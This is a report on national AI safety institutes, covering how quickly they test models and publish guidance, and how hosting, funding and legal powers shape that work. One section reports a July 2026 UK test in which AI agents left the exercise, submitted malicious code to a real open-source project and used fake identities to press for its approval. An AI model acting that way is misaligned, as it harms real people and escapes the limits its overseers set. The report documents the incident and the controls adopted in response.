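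Government institutes can also combine test results with secret intelligence, brief ministers directly, and compare rival companies' models without working inside those companies. Neither kind of access is secure, because both depend on the company's consent, and the events of September showed that a government can also persuade companies to withhold models from an ally. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count American non-profits among the UK institute's growing competitors. They suggest that the institute do more beyond pre-deployment testing, such as helping private testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI agents have done.

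### The testing incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a routine cyber test. An AI agent trying to solve a hacking exercise had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but agents had been acting outside the exercise since 25 July.

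The exercise compared a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in the other run.

The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, as it normally did when measuring a model's full hacking ability. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The institute had no system for watching the test as it ran, so its general security monitoring caught the problem only afterwards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear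 impossible to solve by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

The institute described the test as routine and admitted that it had been too slow to update its own rules; it did not blame haste. That is an organisational failure, which a body with a lot of freedom could have corrected without asking a higher authority. The incident doesn't show whether an older agency would have been more likely to catch the problem in a scheduled safety review or to take even longer to change its rules.

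Similar failures happened outside government. Anthropic found four other incidents in cyber tests that an outside partner had built. Its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The UK institute's organisational form therefore can't be the whole explanation.

In a follow-up published on 23 October, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the exercise in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advised evaluators to take such behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning suggests it believes the people are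 simulated.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. Several of its teams worked on the changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, that most testing could resume. By then the White House had asked American companies to withhold their new models. News that the UK institute could have them again came ten days after the announcement.

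## How guidance, standards and public reports are produced

An institute can warn a developer about a weakness in a phone call, but many more people have to agree on a public document. Staff first settle its scope and write a draft. Colleagues check the science, security staff remove details that could help an attacker, and lawyers look for trade secrets. If the document gives advice, the institute usually asks companies and the public to comment, then revises it. Someone in the parent agency, the department or a minister's office also has to approve the release. More testers and computing power would speed up very little of this process, so a document can take years even when the tests behind it took weeks.

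### Posts, guidelines and formal standards

Short technical posts are the quickest product to publish. The British and American institutes could publish their preliminary findings on Kimi K3 within a week partly because they referred readers to earlier reports for the method. CAISI updated the post about three weeks later, so any mistake in it could have been corrected then.

A national guideline recommends practices to a whole industry. NIST normally releases a draft, collects comments, and then issues another draft or a final version. The comment periods are fairly short. In November 2026, NIST (2026) gave readers 39 days to comment on a classification of attacks on AI systems. NIST says the draft on measuring uplift is open for comment for 90 days.

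A formal standard takes longer because organisations with competing interests have to agree on its requirements. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), experts negotiate a text and national standards bodies vote on drafts, a process that usually takes about three years. An institute can send experts and suggest wording, but it can't set the timetable.

The international network of institutes published a list of practices for automated evaluations before its members had agreed on everything. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes the list, which also includes the questions still open. A company can't certify itself against such a list, but it can start using the agreed parts.

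### NIST's guidelines

NIST released the first draft of its guidance on managing misuse risk in July 2024. SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, sent its comments on 9 September, the deadline (SIIA, 2024). The centre issued a second draft in January 2025, less than six months after the first. No final version appears in NIST's list of the centre's news, which runs to late November 2026.

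Consultation explains only a small part of the delay, because the centre completed a full round of comments and a rewrite in under six months, and almost two years have passed since. The second draft came out days before Donald Trump returned to office, and the Commerce Department replaced the centre's safety mandate that June. The guideline may have lost its sponsors. Staff losses are another possible reason for the delay.

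The benchmark guideline is also unfinished. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre asked for comments between 30 January and 31 March 2026 on advice about choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Eight months later, NIST's list has no final version. NIST has meanwhile opened other consultations, so it seems to start guidelines faster than it finishes them. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes one of these consultations, on a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own AI tests.

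Papers that explain a method, without telling companies what to do, can go through a shorter publication process. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out better ways to calculate the uncertainty in benchmark scores. The centre produced it with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and seems to have released it in February without a public draft.

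Publication can also be delayed after reviewers have approved a document. The economist Julia Lane wrote a study for NIST on how to tell whether AI standards work. According to a note in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2025), the study was approved for release as a public draft in November 2024. NIST had still not released it in June 2025. NIST published what appears to be the same study as an official report in 2026, more than a year after the approval.

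NIST can move quickly when it has to. In October 2026, less than three months after the UK institute's testing incident, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in releasing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents (gHale, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, 2026). NIST had a head start because more than 400 people had discussed AI incidents at its workshop in May. The report on that workshop came out after the practices, around the beginning of November (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The same agency produced the misuse guideline, which suggests that urgency and political support matter at least as much as NIST's procedures. Ten short practices are also much easier to agree on than a long guideline.

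### Two reports on the state of AI

Britain's first public overview of its test results took 25 months, mainly because identifying a trend takes several years of data. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on tests going back to November 2023. The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort experts needed to break them differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

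The institute reported combined results instead of ranking models or developers, and it kept the details of high-risk tasks secret. These choices probably made approval easier, because companies and security officials had less to object to. They also make the report less useful to anyone choosing a model. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives the government's aims as improving public understanding, informing policy and guiding work with developers.

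The report quickly became dated, and by February 2026 the institute had raised its estimate of how fast AI's cyber skills were growing. It had warned readers that the report might not include all recent models.

The UK institute also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, and 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the full edition on 29 January 2025.

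Governments could comment on the drafts, but the writers had the final say. This probably saved a lot of time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by comparison, has governments approve its summaries line by line.

Even so, the first edition was partly out of date when it was published. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced much stronger results from a new model, o3, so Bengio had to add a note about it. The team then published shorter updates, including two in the autumn of 2025, before the second full report in February 2026.

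### DualChem and NIST's evaluation platform

The US centre can share the work of building a test with a company. In February 2025 it announced a research agreement with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models. The first result was DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that Scale published on 28 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed its experience in building tests.

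The questions concern knowledge that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

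The centre got a new mandate, two new names and several new leaders in the 20 months between the agreement and the benchmark, so that gap doesn't show how long the work itself took. Later benchmarks may well be quicker. Scale told FedScoop that it could easily repeat the exercise in other subjects, although it has a commercial reason to say so.

The table compares the main examples. The start dates mark different kinds of event, and the last column is a judgement.

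| Product | Start | Latest stage | Time | Likely main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 post | Model released 16 July 2026 | Published 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Testing |
| International AI Safety Report, first full edition | Commissioned November 2023 | Published 29 January 2025 | Almost 15 months | Writing and review by many experts |
| DualChem | Agreement announced February 2025 | Published 28 October 2026 | 20 months | Unclear |
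| Frontier AI Trends Report | Testing began November 2023 | Published 18 December 2025 | 25 months | Collecting enough data |
| Benchmark guideline | Draft released 30 January 2026 | Comments closed 31 March 2026 | 10 months, unfinished | Unclear |
| Misuse guideline | First draft July 2024 | Second draft January 2025 | 28 months, unfinished | Change of government and mandate |

NIST also tests AI outside the centre. On 27 July 2026 it announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a platform run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division (Bennet, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, 2026). Developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores them on hidden data, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. The first of four phases has three image-analysis tasks, from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and is open to very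 few outside models.

The platform should give NIST a fair way to compare how useful models are for particular jobs. It replaces little of the centre's work, because none of the first tasks measures a dangerous ability. It is also a reason to count output carefully. NIST (2026) presents the centre and the Information Technology Laboratory as separate parts of its AI work, so counting everything NIST publishes on AI would make the centre look more productive than it is.

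### The halt to American model reports

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI directing the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). CAISI's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations, so the order gave some of the most sensitive testing to agencies that keep most of their work secret.

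A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the reasons that unnamed sources gave the newspaper. Officials feared that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. They also disagreed over responsibilities, and some complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

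Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the pause. Reuters reported a claim by a senior Commerce official that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, in about April to help manage the centre. If so, the centre needed agreement from people well outside NIST before it could publish.

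Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June, although questions from Congress are often dated to August. Budd supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the centre publish as much as possible, because its findings on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick why the centre could not publish its assessments and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

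The halt was either narrower or shorter than some accounts imply. Besides the July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, NIST's list includes new guidance and a later assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt or lifted it for them. The centre has still published no new reports devoted to American models, although it had published hardly any between 2024 and the halt.

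The halt may also have changed what the reports cover. In December 2025, NIST assessed Kimi K2 Thinking as highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Khanna cites press reports that the latest assessments omit findings on censorship, even though Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish them "as appropriate". The Kimi K3 assessment may lack them simply because it was a quick joint assessment that covered only cyber skills.

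Political attention can help a report as well as hold it back. When the centre published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, NIST quoted Lutnick as saying that it was "clear that American AI dominates". Reports on Chinese open-weight models are also easier to publish because the centre doesn't need their developers' cooperation or confidential information, so publishing them doesn't by itself show that the administration releases only what flatters American companies.

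Doing the work, finishing it and getting permission to publish it are separate steps, and each can fail on its own. The Journal's sources expected the centre to go on testing during the pause. The finished GLM-5.2 assessment still waited nine days for release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished its framework for voluntary model testing in August but did not release it. Five Democratic senators had already complained that month about opaque standards for judging models, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The administration later refused to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI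 Testing Framework*).

More staff would speed up testing and fewer rounds of review would speed up reports, but neither would help if a senior official objected to publication. To publish despite an objection, the centre would need delegated authority to publish, or a law requiring publication with exceptions for dangerous details.

There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. But Britain published its Trends Report with the risky details removed, so it would be hard to justify pausing all model reports for that reason alone.

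### Whether slow guidance is worth the wait

Defenders of NIST's consultations can cite the adoption of its framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked for ideas in July 2021, published two drafts in 2022 and released the final version in January 2023. Japan decided to align its guidelines with the framework, and a Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence in some cases if they follow NIST's version for generative AI. Formal standards have also attracted users. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it was certified under ISO's standard for managing AI systems, which was published in December 2023.

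NIST's framework also supports the other side of the argument. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months before NIST published the framework's final version, but NIST did not publish the supplement on generative AI until July 2024. For a year and a half, the most widely known guidance on AI risk had no detailed advice on the systems people were most worried about.

Adoption may also be weaker evidence of a framework's effect than it appears. A company can easily accept a framework that asks for procedures but doesn't limit what its models can do, and a long consultation gives companies many chances to weaken the demanding parts. Better evidence would be a test or safeguard that a company added because of the guidance. Such evidence is scarce, partly because AI standards often lack clear measures of success, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. The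 NIST study it covers proposes a "theory of change", which sets out beforehand how a standard should lead to its intended result, so that someone can later check each step.

A slow consensus process seems worthwhile for advice that goes out of date slowly, such as how to report uncertainty or who should take charge in an emergency. It is much less suitable for a list of dangerous abilities, which goes out of date faster. An agency can reduce this problem by publishing dated editions, as NIST does with its classification of attacks on AI systems. Readers can identify the 2026 draft by the year in its number.

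The centre's own guidelines are too new or too unfinished to settle the argument. Developers can use a draft, but they have little reason to commit to one that may change. A better test may come from the centre's agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. NIST says the centre will help evaluate AI that the government is buying for a platform called USAi. Suppliers who want federal business would then have a reason to follow the centre's methods, whether or not they had helped to write them.

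## Institutes hosted by or shared among existing bodies

Outside Britain and the United States, most governments have built their AI safety institutes on existing organisations, so the institutes have an administration and often scientists from the first day. The risk is that such an institute starts fast but achieves less in the long run, because it needs the agreement of its host and partners to hire, spend or set priorities. Japan is the best test of this because its government has published a frank assessment of its institute and is now spending heavily to improve it.

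### Hosts, partners and budgets

Japan, South Korea and Singapore each placed their institute inside a single host organisation, while France, India and Canada divided the work among several organisations. Australia and Germany are the most recent countries to adopt one of these arrangements.

Most of these institutes are small. veda.ng, a personal website that compares the institutes' funding and powers, cites an October 2024 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that most had around $10 million a year. Little had changed for most of them by August 2026, according to the site. The Singaporean and Indian budgets below also come from the site and are less certain than the Japanese government's figures for its own institute. A dash marks a missing figure and doesn't mean that a government has kept it secret.

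| Institute | Host or members | Start | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | February 2024 | About 30, some part-time (March 2026) | ¥380 million, then ¥8.8 billion, from supplementary budgets |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | November 2024 | — | — |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Centre in 2022, institute in May 2024 | — | About S$10 million a year |
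| France (INESIA) | Four existing organisations | January 2025 | — | — |
| India | A central hub with academic and other partners | Announced January 2025 | — | At most ₹204.6 million |
| Canada | A federal institute with outside research partners | Funded April 2024, launched November 2024 | — | C$50 million over five years |
| Australia | Federal government | Announced November 2025, due to start in early 2026 | — | A$29.9 million |
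| Germany | Undecided | Decision in June 2026 | — | — |

National AI spending figures can make an institute look much better funded than it is. South Korea put ₩10.1 trillion into AI in its 2026 budget, but according to veda.ng this is industrial policy spending, not the institute's operating money. India allocated ₹204.6 million, about 0.2% of its national AI programme, to all work on safe and trusted AI, so the institute's share may be smaller.

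The hosts provided different resources. Singapore's centre had a S$50 million start-up grant from 2022, and the country's approach to testing AI dates from 2019, according to CFG. IPA formally hosts Japan's institute and gave it a secretariat, but the institute is partly federated in practice because much of the relevant science was in four other organisations: the industrial science institute AIST, the communications laboratory NICT, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and the research institute RIKEN.

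According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), France's INESIA brings together four organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. Each can keep its own staff and equipment, which saves the cost of building a new laboratory. In India's hub-and-spoke design, the central body relies on partners to take on projects. Canada channels much of its research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds academics, and the National Research Council, which runs government laboratories.

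### What coordination costs in Japan

Decisions about Japan's institute (J-AISI) can involve many people. According to J-AISI (2026), a council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety with 12 ministries and agencies. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, chairs a steering committee that reviews the institute's projects and includes the ministries and partner laboratories. She works part-time and is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. The host agency, IPA, answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency.

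Funding takes a similar route. Japan's economy ministry described one programme for the institute in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). The Cabinet Office transfers the money to the ministry, the ministry passes it to IPA as a grant, and IPA hires private companies to do much of the work. By March 2027 the programme should produce a guide to AI agents, a tool for testing them, three datasets, software for evaluating models and a scheme for certifying AI systems. A laboratory with its own engineers and budget could start on the testing tool without a transfer, grant or contract.

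J-AISI's own *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose members have different information policies and computing environments, and whose many layers of governance make it "difficult to respond flexibly and promptly". The different information policies matter a great deal for testing, because a developer that trusts one laboratory with an unreleased model may not want four others to see it.

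Expanding the institute has also needed coordination. On 19 December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to gather people from every ministry and from industry and universities. The Cabinet Office began asking ministries for staff in mid-February and planned for 13 secondees to arrive between April and July 2026, so the last could start seven months after the prime minister's instruction. The secondees would stay for only one or two years. Five would work mainly on guidelines for particular industries, three on security and three on administration.

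The Cabinet Office also held separate hearings with the four national laboratories in March, and met the ministries twice, before presenting its plan on 7 April. The five weeks this took were not a long delay. It is more telling that, more than two years after the institute opened, someone said during the consultation that the partners needed a regular place to speak frankly.

These drawbacks explain only part of the institute's difficulties. J-AISI also blames a national shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil-service pay, both of which a new unit in Tokyo would have faced.

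### From guides to model tests

Japan's Cabinet Office found in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), its draft plan for strengthening the institute, that the institute lacked the staff and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or test models. The institute used the national laboratories' results but did not direct their work. NII, for example, helped build a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, which the institute then gave to other countries under its own name. The institute also released a tool that checks models for harmful answers, built by the electronics company NEC and other contractors. The Cabinet Office concluded that a lack of people and money had limited the institute to producing guides for companies.

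Japan's institute is small but productive. In the year to March 2026, around 30 people, not all of them full-time, released the NEC tool as open-source software and published guidance on data quality, AI incidents and the job of a chief AI officer. They also helped the economy ministry update the national AI guidelines for business. The website veda.ng calls most of the network beyond Britain, the US and the EU "a letterhead", which is unfair to Japan. But none of these products gave ministers information about what a new frontier model could do.

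The institute has since started to answer that question. Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, mentions an evaluation of how well models can write code that exploits software flaws. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 out of 16 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. The institute described open-weight models' ability as "limited". It published this within about four months of GLM-5.2's release.

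J-AISI signed memorandums with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026. The Cabinet Office's summary of the Anthropic agreement covers sharing good practice, developing tests and exchanging views on future technology. It doesn't mention testing models before their release, although the plan for the institute includes evaluating new products from companies that have signed memorandums.

The next table gives each institute's earliest dated product or test. Times run from the first public announcement where possible, as in the comparison of the British and American institutes.

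| Institute | Earliest dated product or test | Time | Tests frontier models itself? | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Red-teaming guide, 25 September 2024 | At most 9 months | Yes, by October 2026 | Guides, Japanese-language tests, tools for industry |
| South Korea | — | — | Tests models, but which ones is unclear | Policy research, red-teaming |
| Singapore | Red-teamed a frontier model by September 2024 | At most 4 months after taking on the role | Yes | Testing methods, joint exercises |
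| France | — | — | Unclear | New evaluations, shared test facilities |
| India | — | — | No published series of tests | Research through partners |
| Canada | Research fund with the UK, 30 July 2025 | At most 16 months | Unclear | Funding and coordinating research |
| Australia | — | — | Planned | Research, engineering, policy |
| Germany | None yet | — | Planned | Analysis of advanced models |

The first products are too different to rank. A guide takes more work than a progress report, Canada's fund pays for research but does not report any, and Singapore's centre had existed for two years before it became an institute.

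Several of these bodies are doing work that the British and American institutes are badly placed to do. J-AISI is leading JAI-Trust, a project to build Japanese safety tests, in which eight groups work on subjects such as bias, false information, leaks of private data and AI agents. Nearly 500 people attended its public event in May 2026. Models can behave differently in different languages, as the US centre found with Kimi K2 Thinking, so an English test may miss a problem that a Japanese user would meet.

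J-AISI also works on particular industries. More than 30 organisations have joined its working group on testing AI in practice, which has covered healthcare and robotics. In October 2026 the institute named education and AI that handles geographic data as further priorities. South Korea's institute has been studying attacks on models that take in images and sound as well as text. These subjects need local knowledge or specialised equipment more than early access to the strongest model, so a small institute can do useful work on them without a budget as large as Britain's.

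### Does hosting mean a fast start and a low ceiling?

Hosting helped Japan open its institute quickly. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced it on 21 December 2023, and IPA opened the secretariat eight weeks later. But the institute's first substantial guidance came no faster than elsewhere. The American centre issued its draft guidelines on misuse about eight months after it was announced, and the Japanese guide to red-teaming may have taken nine.

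Singapore is a better example of a fast start, because its institute took over a team and research programme that already dealt with trust in digital technology. The EU AI Office started slowly despite its older roots. The host's existing work seems to matter more than whether an institute has a host at all.

The evidence that hosted or shared institutes can produce only a limited amount comes mainly from the first two years of Japan's institute. It had about 30 people and ¥380 million from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. It could ask the national laboratories for help but could not tell them what to do.

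Having a host has not prevented the Japanese government from greatly expanding the institute, which remains in IPA. The supplementary budget for 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion, 23 times the earlier amount. At the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses, ¥200 to the pound, that is about £44 million, or two-thirds of the UK institute's budget for 2025/26. The official roadmap would increase the staff to 60 in fiscal year 2026 and to 100 by 2028, but Takaichi wants 200, to match Britain.

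Some of this limit remains, however, because supplementary budgets are one-off. A scientist deciding whether to leave a permanent job will want to know what happens when the money runs out. The Cabinet Office's summary of the ordinary AI budget for 2026, *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, lists ¥1.1 billion for governing AI, out of a total of ¥502.7 billion, and has no separate line for the institute. The governing Liberal Democratic Party's digital committee therefore asked for stable yearly grants. It also wanted the institute to be free to pay experts more than civil-service salaries.

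The committee's other main proposal was that the Cabinet Office supervise the institute jointly with the existing ministries, which would require a change in the law. The Cabinet Office is close to the prime minister, so it could more easily get ministries and laboratories to cooperate, but joint supervision would also add another supervisor to an institute that already complains of too many layers. The proposal is likely to help only if the Cabinet Office uses its position to settle disputes and leaves routine decisions to the director.

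Meanwhile, the partner laboratories have their own plans. In October 2026, NICT and two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet, announced a platform that will continually test AI models with borderline questions. They hope to have it running in the next fiscal year, according to *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤* (2026), a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. J-AISI is also building a test environment. The two could complement each other, since the Cabinet Office wants the institute to try out NICT's methods, and a second way of testing can reveal mistakes in the first. But Japan could also end up paying twice for similar software.

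Hosting seems to have limited Japan's institute less than its original budget did. The institute's lack of authority over the laboratories comes from its design, and money alone won't solve that. However, an institute with 100 people of its own would need the laboratories less, so adding staff may be the government's real solution.

### What small institutes gain from joint testing

In the international network's joint exercises, several institutes test the same model and compare results. Members presented the second exercise, on evaluating models across languages, in Paris in February 2025. The detailed report followed in June, and reports on a third exercise came out in July. According to the Cabinet Office, Japan leads the network's work on joint testing, and Singapore's institute published the detailed reports on its website. Two institutes with modest budgets have therefore done much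 of the organising.

Testing across languages suits a group of small institutes well. Judging whether a model's answer in Japanese or Korean is harmful takes fluent speakers who know local laws and customs, and even the UK institute can't employ such people for every language. An institute that contributes results in its own language gets a comparison with all the others, which it could not have produced alone.

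Joint exercises probably help less with testing whether AI models can assist with hacking or biological weapons. These tests depend on scarce specialists, expensive computing and information that governments are reluctant to share with nine other members. An institute can learn from another member's methods during an exercise, but the exercise does not fill gaps in its staff, such as the lack of a biologist.

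Agreeing on a test also takes time. J-AISI's annual report notes that coordination is harder because countries have organised their institutes differently. Britain, for instance, put policy and technical decisions in one ministry, while J-AISI waits for policy from the Cabinet Office and other ministries. An exercise with many members is likely to be held up until the last of them gets approval.

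The exercises also seem to have become rarer. Akinai's list of J-AISI's international activities contains no new joint exercise between July 2025 and October 2026. Members may have run others without publicising them, but the network's main recent product was an agreed list of practices and open questions. J-AISI reports that some members are now exploring technical cooperation in pairs, which requires fewer institutes to sign off. The British and American institutes published their joint report on Kimi K3 only a week after the model's release.

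The AI safety institutes of Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 researchers and engineers. They discussed testing models in different languages and cultures, and the security of AI systems. Both institutes have to adapt methods that others developed mainly in English, so they have good reason to share tests, but they have announced no joint project or timetable.

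Institutes can also pool money. In July 2025 the British and Canadian institutes announced a fund of about ¥3 billion, or £15 million at the Cabinet Office's rate, for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The Canadian institute's total budget is about C$10 million a year, so it could hardly have set up a programme of that size alone. The joint tests and the fund let small institutes take part in work they could not do alone, but neither enables them to test a new model quickly when their own government asks.

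### Australia's and Germany's choices

Australia's institute has the same limit and a small budget. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, announced it on 25 November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding, and the government planned to open it in early 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute* describes teams for research, engineering and policy that work alongside existing regulators and the National AI Centre. The first job adverts covered chemical and biological misuse, cyber-attacks, loss of control over AI, and influence campaigns.

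That is a lot to do with A$29.9 million. The blog hey.paris argues that because Australia imports its frontier models, its institute may end up testing them after their release in other countries. It suggests choosing a speciality, such as how models used in Australian public services handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules. This fits Japan's experience, where work on the local language produced results sooner than frontier testing did. QOSHE's opinion piece *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026) proposed a bigger institute, with spending of up to A$100 million a year.

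Germany has yet to settle the location and remit of its AI security institute, DE-AISI, which its National Security Council agreed to create in June 2026. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare. The broader remit would involve more ministries and agencies, and so require more of the coordination that has slowed Japan.

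Wählisch advises Germany to copy the British institute's openness about its July 2026 testing accident and to avoid the practices that led to it. DE-AISI should limit what AI agents can access, watch them throughout a test, and have outsiders review serious incidents. It should also have stable funding and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings, since a new government changed the American centre's purpose so easily.

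Most of Wählisch's other advice is about how to divide work between DE-AISI and other bodies. DE-AISI already draws on experts from the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, and its work could overlap with the EU AI Office's. Unless their roles are clear, several bodies could test the same model, reach different conclusions and each expect another to respond. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which tests DE-AISI will run, when it will support another agency, and who can demand action when it finds a serious threat.

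This advice is inferred from a few foreign cases, and nobody has yet shown that an institute with clearer boundaries works faster. The Japanese evidence supports it, though, and suggests that Germany should also decide early who directs the experts DE-AISI borrows. If they still answer to their home agencies, the institute's director may have to negotiate for their time whenever a test is urgent.

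## Legal powers and a basis in statute

A law can give an AI safety institute power over companies, such as the right to demand a model, a document or a change to a product. It can also protect the institute itself, because a minister acting alone can't abolish or redirect a body whose existence and duties are set by the legislature. An institute can have either without the other. The EU AI Office has strong powers but is part of the European Commission, while the main American bill would make the US centre permanent but leave its dealings with companies voluntary.

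Legal power over companies should speed up access, since a developer that must eventually comply has less to bargain over. It can also slow the work down, because officials who may end up fining a company have to state their legal basis, keep records that would stand up in court and hear the company's side. A company that may be fined also has good reason to let its lawyers answer questions that an engineer might otherwise have answered by phone.

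Legal protection affects speed less directly. Researchers are more likely to leave a good job for an institute that will still exist in five years, and developers may be more willing to sign long agreements with it. But passing a law can take years, and legislators may be slow to amend the institute's legal duties when new risks appear.

### The AI Office's place and staff

The AI Act gives the Commission the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and the Commission delegates this work to the AI Office. The office sits in the directorate-general for digital policy, under Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Its staff can build a case for a fine, but the Commission has to adopt the decision to impose it. The Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024 and could reorganise it by another. The enforcement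 duties are harder to remove, because that would take a new EU law.

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a reply by Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure in July. By either count, the unit has fewer than half as many people as the UK institute has technical staff, and it has to supervise companies as well as understand their models.

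The Commission's recruitment rules make hiring harder. Permanent officials enter through EU-wide competitions, which can take a year or more. The office has also advertised contract posts for technology specialists. These are quicker to fill, but at the Commission's headquarters they last six years at most. Both routes are normally open only to EU citizens, so the office can't easily hire the British and American researchers who staff many of the leading laboratories' safety teams.

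Outside experts make up for some of this. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* describes a scientific panel of 60 specialists that gives opinions on models, their risks and ways of testing them. The panel can also formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. National authorities may also ask for the panel's help under rules published on EUR-Lex, and the AI Office has to process their requests.

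### The code of practice

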